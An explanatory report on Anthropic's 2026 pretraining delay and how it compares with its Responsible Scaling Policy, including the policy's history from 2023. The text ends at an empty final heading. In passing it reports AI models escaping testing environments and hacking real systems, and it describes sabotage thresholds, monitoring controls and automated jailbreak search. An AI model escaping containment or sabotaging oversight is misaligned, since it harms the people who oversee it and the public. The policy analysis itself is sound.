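# Anthropic's January 2027 pretraining delay and its Responsible Scaling Policy

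## What Anthropic announced and how to judge it against the policy

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until January 2027. He also described a rule against immediately using a new model to help develop its successors, a pause in releases, a slower internal rollout of one model, and a large transfer of staff to safety work. His first essay, published in September, had asked the whole industry to slow down. The second came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

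If the policy required these measures, Anthropic would have to take them again whenever the same conditions arose. Otherwise, the company's leadership chose to take them and could decide differently in February.

Judging by the essay, most of the measures look like additions to the policy rather than applications of it. Amodei called them "first steps towards voluntarily following" a law he wants Congress to pass, and he based the training delay on a standard the company had "recently decided" to adopt. The holds on using and releasing finished models are harder to classify, because they depend on safeguards, which are the policy's subject.

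That answer is provisional for two reasons. First, a step can be voluntary in Amodei's sense and still be required by the policy, which is itself a voluntary framework. Second, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the essay came weeks after Anthropic said it meets its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. Given the timing, the new measures may be a response to that finding under the policy, although Amodei's paragraph on the training delay does not mention the threshold.

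### The measures, stage by stage

Companies build a large AI model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone who steals the weights has the model. Later training makes the model useful. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Internal deployment begins when the company's own staff and systems start to use the model. They can use it to write code and run experiments for the next model, so it may speed up work on its successor before any customer has seen it. The last stage, which may never happen, is general release to the public or to all customers.

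The pretraining delay applies at the start of this sequence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", moving the start from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, copied the paragraph to the discussion forum LessWrong on the day it appeared. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

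Anthropic is delaying only the pretraining run. Its other research continues, which limits how much the delay slows progress. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thought the group's model somewhat understated the effect. The two judgments are compatible because Amodei was talking about a company's place in the race, while Lifland was estimating the change in when dangerous AI arrives.

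*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI* (2026). The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to make later AI models more capable. Amodei presented it as an experiment that may be extended. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), attributes the gap to the pressure to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors.

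Two more measures concern models that Anthropic had already built. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as writing that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. The pause lasts until Anthropic can improve its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei did not give the pause a fixed length.

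Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model". In the meantime, the company limited the model's use, kept testing it and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The delay applied to one model, which he does not name, and "full" implies that some staff or systems had access throughout. The past tense suggests that the restriction may have ended before he wrote this.

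He introduced both holds with the remark that "our approach has led us to accept costly delays", which makes them examples of how Anthropic already worked. He presented the pretraining delay, however, as the result of a new decision. This small difference is one reason to compare each measure with the policy separately.

The staff transfers do not belong to any one stage. The usual summary, that Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work, combines two groups. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that over recent months the company had reassigned dozens of its technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date set for their return. Most of them came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running a trained model). When the essay appeared on 30 November, the company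 was still transferring more than 100 other employees. Constantin reports that these include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. The number of transfers does not show how many people remain on capability work.

Amodei also listed some security work. According to Parekh, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models to find many of them. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Outside evaluators, including the AI safety nonprofit METR, now work inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". This follows a commitment in his September essay.

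### The reason Anthropic gave

Amodei wrote that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for the next generation of models. The extra weeks were mainly for better protecting the next model's weights and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on the intentions and values its makers had in mind.

Delaying pretraining for security makes sense because the run creates the model's weights, and protections against theft have to be ready before those weights are worth stealing. The alignment reason is less clear, since much alignment work happens in later training. Anthropic may have wanted to change something about pretraining itself, or a later start may simply give its alignment researchers more time before the model is finished. Anthropic does not explain this in its paragraph on the delay.

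Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had acted proactively, and that the delay did not result from any safety or security incident or from "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred".

Amodei denied only that an incident caused the pretraining delay. Incidents had happened, and Johnson recalls a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. The denial does not cover the pause in general release, which Amodei attributed to Anthropic examining its classifiers and finding them inadequate. That is a shortfall in a safeguard rather than an incident, but it is still a finding about existing models, and by Amodei's account the pretraining delay did not depend on such a finding.

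He had a particular reason to address the point. Nolan reports that rumors had spread in the AI industry over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company has since published the paper on this work and said that the result has no real-world consequences. Neither report connects the encryption work to the delay.

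The public evidence for the stated reason is Amodei's word, which leaves open how far to believe it. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and computing power on later training anyway, "as part of a natural cycle". In that case, the company could make the same announcement and give up little. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a chief executive who used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead could expect someone inside to blow the whistle. That risk makes an outright lie less likely, but it does less to rule out Archimedes' version, in which nobody needs to lie because the company could have good safety reasons for a pause that also fits its schedule.

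The stock market's reaction doesn't show why Anthropic delayed the training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the business much, or they liked something else in the news.

### What "six weeks" refers to

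Amodei said the six-week delay applies to "the pretraining of our next model", and Reuters, the Associated Press, Lotz and Constantin all reported it that way.

Several headlines give a different impression. The summary of Johnson's article stated that Anthropic had delayed a model's release by six weeks, and the opening paragraphs merge the pretraining delay with the holds on release and internal use. They also apply Amodei's condition about progress "by January" to the merged delay, although he set it for pretraining. The essay does not support that account, but the passage Johnson later quotes, which gives no length for the release pause, is accurate. Nolan's headline describes Anthropic as pausing "the release of its next AI model", while the text correctly describes a delay in training. Gangwar's headline, about a Claude model delayed by at least six weeks, could refer to either training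 or release, but the article itself is accurate. The CNN report by Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the release pause and gives no length for it in the headline or summary, which matches what Amodei wrote.

The mix-up matters because the two measures apply to different models. The pretraining delay applies to a model that does not exist yet, while the release pause applies to models that Anthropic has already trained or is close to finishing. Pretraining of the next model will begin in January at the earliest, and it will need further training and testing before any release. Someone who believed in a six-week release delay would instead expect a new Claude model in mid-January. The models covered by the release pause could come out sooner than that or much later, depending on the classifiers.

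Even for pretraining, the figure of "at least six weeks" is rough. The gap between a November start and a January start could be anywhere from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). Six weeks is 42 days, so the figure rules out the shortest of these gaps and allows most of the others.

### A test for each measure

A measure can relate to the policy in one of three ways. It implements the policy if the text requires it. It extends the policy if it makes an existing requirement stricter or if the company adds it to the policy. It is outside the policy if the company could drop it without breaching the policy.

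Suppose an AI company's policy has one rule: an outside firm must audit its security once a year, and the company must fix any serious fault before it trains another model. When the company has its yearly audit in March, it is implementing its policy. When it amends the rule in June to require two audits a year, it is extending the policy, because a single audit would now be a breach. If the chief executive had instead announced the second audit in a blog post, without amending the rule, the auditors would do the same work and might find the same faults. But that audit would be outside the policy, because the company could cancel it without breaking its rule.

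Suppose the company delays training its next model by six weeks. The delay can implement the policy even though the rule does not mention delays. If the March audit found a serious fault that takes six weeks to repair, the delay implements the policy, because the company had no other way to comply. If the audit found nothing serious and the company only wanted better locks, the same delay falls outside the policy. The delay's length and cost are the same in both cases, so its status depends on whether something happened that is a reason to wait under the rule.

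Amodei's explanation matters a great deal in judging the actual measures. A denial that an incident led to the pretraining delay rules out only one possible trigger. A policy can also require a company to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or when an assessment finds a safeguard too weak.

The test classifies measures by whether they are obligatory and doesn't assess their merit. An extra audit announced in a blog post may prevent more harm than the compulsory one. A measure's classification can also change. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its steps over time, and Parekh describes them as experiments for now. If the company wrote the 14-day bar into the policy next spring, the bar would go from being outside the policy to being an extension of it, even if its length stayed the same.

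Even a written requirement binds Anthropic only to a limited extent. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity about version 3.0 of the policy, stressed in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company has always been able to revise it, and that the text has always included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other AI developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic can therefore breach only the version in force at the time, which for the November measures is version 3.4. It would have to change the text to drop a measure written into the policy, but it could stop following one that exists only in an essay without revising anything.

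## What the current policy requires and what it only recommends

Version 3.4 mainly requires Anthropic to assess its models, publish its findings and follow set procedures when it makes decisions, but leaves most of those decisions open. The company promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, and both depend on what its competitors are doing. No clause sets conditions for starting a pretraining run, and none makes the company wait a fixed number of days before using a finished model.

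Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It contains firm commitments, plans, and recommendations to the whole industry. The verbs usually show which is which, although "will" is more binding in some places than in others.

### What "will", "strive" and "should" commit Anthropic to

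The firm commitments use "will" for actions within Anthropic's control. One is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", which anyone can check against the publication dates. Others cover who approves those reports, how staff can report breaches and how the company changes the policy. Anthropic introduces its governance rules with the document's plainest wording, "We commit".

The policy uses weaker language for plans than for requirements. Anthropic "will strive" to advance its recommendations to the industry and "will work toward" regular outside review of its reports. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety and security projects with target dates. The policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one is not a breach as long as the company reports the failure.

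The recommendations use "should" and are addressed to "a frontier developer" rather than to Anthropic. The company treats them as a "north star" for its planning but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is in tension with the November announcement, in which the company delayed a training run on its own. Six weeks may be too short to cause the problem, but the policy's introduction does not support pausing alone.

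The exception to these patterns is the policy's table of capability thresholds, where one column, headed "our plan as a company", is full of sentences that begin "We will". A footnote describes the column as "an overview, not as indicating any separate or additional plans", so each of these sentences is only as firm a commitment as the passage it summarizes, and several summarize Roadmap goals.

According to the table, Anthropic will perform systematic alignment assessments once AI can automate research. The matching Roadmap goal had a target date of 1 October 2026, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most useful. The company still runs alignment assessments, but that line of the table no longer has a dated goal. Anthropic made the change by editing a web page, but it would have needed the board's approval to drop the line if it had been a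 firm commitment in the policy.

### Four thresholds, and none for cyberattack

The table lists four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic states what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections it already applies to its stronger models. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to do the same. RAND SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A system secured to that level should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

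| Threshold | Definition | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections: misuse classifiers at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", controlled exemptions for trusted users, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
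| Novel chemical and biological weapons | AI that can replace the rare experts (perhaps hundreds worldwide) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with effects at least as bad as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses; identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers too, which probably requires security close to RAND SL4 |
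| Sabotage by misaligned models | AI that people rely on heavily, with broad access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI will not commit such sabotage, based on restricted access, code review, monitoring, and tests of what models can do and tend to do |
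| Automated research | AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security; Anthropic currently tests only for AI research | Complete ambitious security projects; log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems; assess alignment systematically; find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does; publish the results in Risk Reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the AI itself, probably with SL4 security and controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass |

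Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards declines as AI abilities grow. For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry, but does not guarantee this. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk. A company could do that and still fall well short of the recommended standard if its rivals did worse.

The automated research threshold has the most complicated definition, and several of the policy's other duties depend on it. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company sees or expects a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.

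Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Progress at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling research effort does not always double the resulting progress.

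Progress must be faster than both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Under the July amendment, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even though AI would then be doing a great deal of the work.

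None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so the policy sets no level of hacking ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model that could break into power grids would not cross any threshold through that ability alone. Anthropic could still analyze the danger in a Risk Report, because the policy's list of threats is a minimum. The Roadmap also includes a project to investigate attacks automatically, starting with cyberattacks on some of the company's products. If the misuse classifiers behind the pause in general release guard against hacking, the threshold table has no standard for judging them.

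### When a Risk Report is due

The policy's main product is the Risk Report. Unlike a system card, which Anthropic publishes alongside a new model, it covers the company's models together and follows its own schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next one is due by the end of February 2027.

Each report describes the situation on a chosen coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication. It must include every model available to the public on that date. It must include an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those of the models in an earlier report. Such models include, at a minimum, any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

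Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed. The company then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

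The analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that a new model poses a much greater risk of sabotage than earlier models, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff start using a model on 1 December and Anthropic makes the determination on 10 December, the analysis is due by 9 January, and staff may keep using the model in the meantime. If Anthropic did not make the determination until February, the analysis would not be due until March.

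### What a report must contain, and who reviews it

Anthropic must describe which threats it considered and why, how each model performed in tests of its abilities and alignment, and what safeguards were in place. It must then estimate the remaining risk after those safeguards, and discuss whether it has crossed any of the thresholds and whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry. Finally, it must explain "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify the risks. That wording allows Anthropic to conclude that they don't, but no clause specifies what it must do in that case.

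In the report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, any Roadmap goals it missed, and decisions to start using riskier models internally between reports. Some of the November measures should therefore appear in the next report, whether or not the policy required them.

Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes". It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The description binds the company a little, because Anthropic can abandon the safeguard only if it reports the change.

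Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After deciding, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

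The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, the claim that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

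The policy requires outside review only when a report meets two conditions. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold, and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A lightly redacted report on a highly capable model could therefore go without outside review, unless the trust asked for it. The threshold table mentions outside review without the redaction condition, but the table is only an overview, so the narrower rule applies.

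Anthropic may not have a highly capable model in this sense. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, but assessed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting it.

When a review takes place, the reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving theirs. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticize the reasoning, the redactions and the company's conduct, but they cannot stop a training run or a release.

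### What the Roadmap binds Anthropic to

Under the policy, Anthropic must maintain a Roadmap, publish it with redactions, report whether it meets the Roadmap's goals, and set new goals when it does. Anthropic does not have to meet the goals. It "will strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it cannot achieve it, which leaves it free to make goals easier for other reasons.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic listed five current goals:

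- by 15 December 2026, publish a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies;
- by 1 January 2027, build a system that investigates attacks on its products with little or no human help;
- by 1 January 2027, establish central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior;
- by 15 January 2027, publish proposals for governments on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to;
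- by 1 July 2027, complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

None of these goals requires Anthropic to finish the work before training or releasing a model. The goal on the pace of development is closest to the subject of Amodei's essay, but it concerns proposals to policymakers and does not require Anthropic to slow down. The security goal overlaps with his reason for the pretraining delay, but its deadline is almost six months after the new start date. Anthropic could therefore begin training in January with much of the list unfinished and still be on schedule.

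The Roadmap's record so far is mixed. Anthropic met its goal of building an automated method of finding jailbreaks that would outperform all the participants in its bug bounty, about three months early. It tested the method on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The method beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is some evidence that public deadlines help the company get things done, because it had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal.

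Anthropic has changed other goals too. *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier versions, shows that it postponed one stage of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that the people working on it could do other security work. The project began as a plan to simulate isolated networks and matching physical protections. In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the project. It had built the prototype environments but had not focused on the physical protections.

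The alignment goal shows what happens when Anthropic falls short of a goal. The company had planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, but admitted that it had done so less extensively than intended. It had also promised to check samples of its later-stage training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes the values and character it wants its models to have. It tried this, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. That may have been sensible. Anthropic explained the decision publicly, which is all the policy requires, and then removed the goal.

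Anthropic also wrote in the Roadmap that its models could plausibly automate AI research "as soon as early 2027". It said it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but it did not promise to hold back the models if the work was late.

### Which clauses reach training, internal use and release

The policy does not use the word "pretraining", but two passages could cover the start of a training run. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", and the appendix on competitors includes promises to delay "AI development". The first passage requires the officer's approval but sets no standard for giving it. The policy does not define "relevant", and the officer also makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

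The policy covers internal deployment in more detail, but nearly all of its requirements there concern reporting, and no clause stops staff from using a model on the day its training ends. Anthropic must publish analyses of its riskiest internal models and later review its decisions to deploy them. The alignment goal it retired in October went a little further by calling for an alignment audit of each notably risky internal model. But that goal also provided that the officer "can (and usually will)" allow staff to use a new model temporarily before the audit is complete. The August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, so Anthropic must either continue that review or report the change.

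General release comes closest to having a real condition. If a model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plan allows its release only with classifiers at least as robust as the company's original ones. But this minimum is based on an earlier model's safeguards, and Amodei complained in November that the classifiers were not good enough for "more capable models", so a classifier could meet the policy's minimum and still fall short of his standard. It is also unclear how strong the promise is, because the policy reads "We will maintain or improve", while the Roadmap reads "We plan to maintain or improve" and then adds that the protections "will be at least as rigorous" as today's.

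In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that version 3.0 had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The later amendments added no new conditions for release, so the criticism also applies to version 3.4. It is a little too strong, given the floor for classifiers, but it is right about most of the text. Mowshowitz did find some value in the procedures. In the LessWrong copy of the post, he picked out the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the trust can block a big advance in capabilities. Those procedures can make it harder to hide a bad decision and sometimes harder to make one.

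### When Anthropic promises to delay

The promises to delay are in Appendix A, a one-page list of commitments that depend on competitors. It describes three scenarios.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if the company has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations to the industry. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The duty ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

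The case "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and it will delay development and deployment until it can.

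"General upleveling" applies when a single competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. In that case, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up but "will not necessarily delay" anything.

Many cases meet neither condition. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model. One rival will have its own in two months and can show that it is safe, while another will have one in three months but cannot show that it is safe. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not far enough ahead, and the second does not apply because not all its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay. If the rival that could not show its model was safe then dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the other rival's protections before going further, even though Anthropic's own model had not changed.

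Because of the collective action problem described in the policy's introduction, Anthropic promises to hold back only when doing so would not hand the lead to someone less careful. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Uncertainty weakens it further, because Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot find "clear" or "strong" evidence, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

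Even outside the three scenarios, Anthropic writes in the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Anthropic added this statement in April, explaining that it had always been free to pause when it saw fit and was only making that clearer. Amodei's reason for delaying pretraining, to reach a higher standard of alignment and security, fits this statement well. But Anthropic could strongly consider a pause and decide against it, so the statement does not require the delay.

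### How Anthropic changes the policy, and what it had changed by December

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This clause does not give the trust a veto. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a new rule and bring it into force on the same day. It must also record the differences in a changelog.

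Anthropic amended version 3.0 of the policy four times between April and July 2026, sometimes on points as small as who may read an unredacted report. A 14-day rule would have been significant enough to include, even as an experiment. Amodei, as chief executive, is one of the two people who propose changes.

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, two days after the essay, and the page still listed version 3.4 as current. The company has to publish any amendment by the day it takes effect, so this is good evidence that the policy did not yet include the November measures, which Amodei hoped to "formalize over time".

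If the policy did oblige Anthropic to take any of them, the obligation has to come from the text it adopted in July.

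## How Anthropic's duty to pause changed between 2023 and 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required the company to stop training if its safeguards were not ready for a model's abilities, with almost no exception for what competitors were doing. Anthropic loosened that duty in later versions and dropped it in February 2026, when it introduced the current, narrower promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do.

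### The promise in version 1.0

Version 1.0 relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little risk. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to define the dangerous abilities that would place a model at that level, and the tests for them, before training any ASL-3 model.

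The protections were of two kinds. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly security for the model's weights, in place before it trained a model at that level. It had to have deployment measures, such as systems to detect misuse, in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

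A model can become dangerous partway through training, so Anthropic planned to test each model every time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to be dangerous, so that it could not become dangerous between two tests.

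If a test gave a warning and the containment measures were missing, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too conservative, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until the company had defined that level and put the containment measures for it in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

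To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic ruled out judging its own models safer merely because other companies' models were dangerous too. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

### What changed by version 2.2

In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By then, Anthropic used capability thresholds to define the dangerous abilities and "ASL" to refer only to the safeguards.

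If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also could not train another model of equal or greater ability until it met the ASL-3 standard for weight security. Once it met that standard, training could continue even if the protections against misuse were not ready.

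Version 1.0 had also made training depend mainly on security, so other changes were more important. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below it. As a result, version 2.2 mentioned an ASL-4 security standard but gave little detail beyond that it should stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights.

The exception for competitors also became much broader. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. This could include an ordinary commercial rival, whereas the example in version 1.0 was a rogue state. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in such a case. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the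 US government to regulate.

Version 2.2 no longer required the security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that too few people could steal the weights this way to significantly affect the risk. But it relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, since it activated its ASL-3 protections that same month.

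### Why Anthropic dropped the duty

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contained neither the general promise nor the rule about pausing training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them only if competitors strengthen theirs or it has a clear lead.

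Anthropic's main stated reason was the collective action problem. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than he had expected in 2023. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this a "grey zone" and expected Anthropic to be in it for a long time. He thought that if the company paused there, outsiders would mostly see it as crying wolf.

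The science of testing models was also immature. Anthropic had said so in October 2024, when it dropped the sixfold safety margin. In version 3.0, it admitted that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Karnofsky thought the duty to pause made judgments about thresholds worse. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the incentive.

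Finally, governments had not turned the voluntary rules into law. Karnofsky had hoped in 2023 that company policies would help build support for regulation that applied to everyone. He found policymakers much more willing to require what companies already did than to require a pause. Without such a law, Anthropic would have had to meet the higher security standards alone. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed hackers within about two years unless the company paused, "potentially for years", or restricted its work to similar effect.

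The case for dropping the duty to pause depends mainly on the argument about competitors. Unclear thresholds and weak tests support dropping it only if a pause by one company does little good. Otherwise, they are reasons to write a better trigger for a pause, and they could equally justify pausing earlier.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

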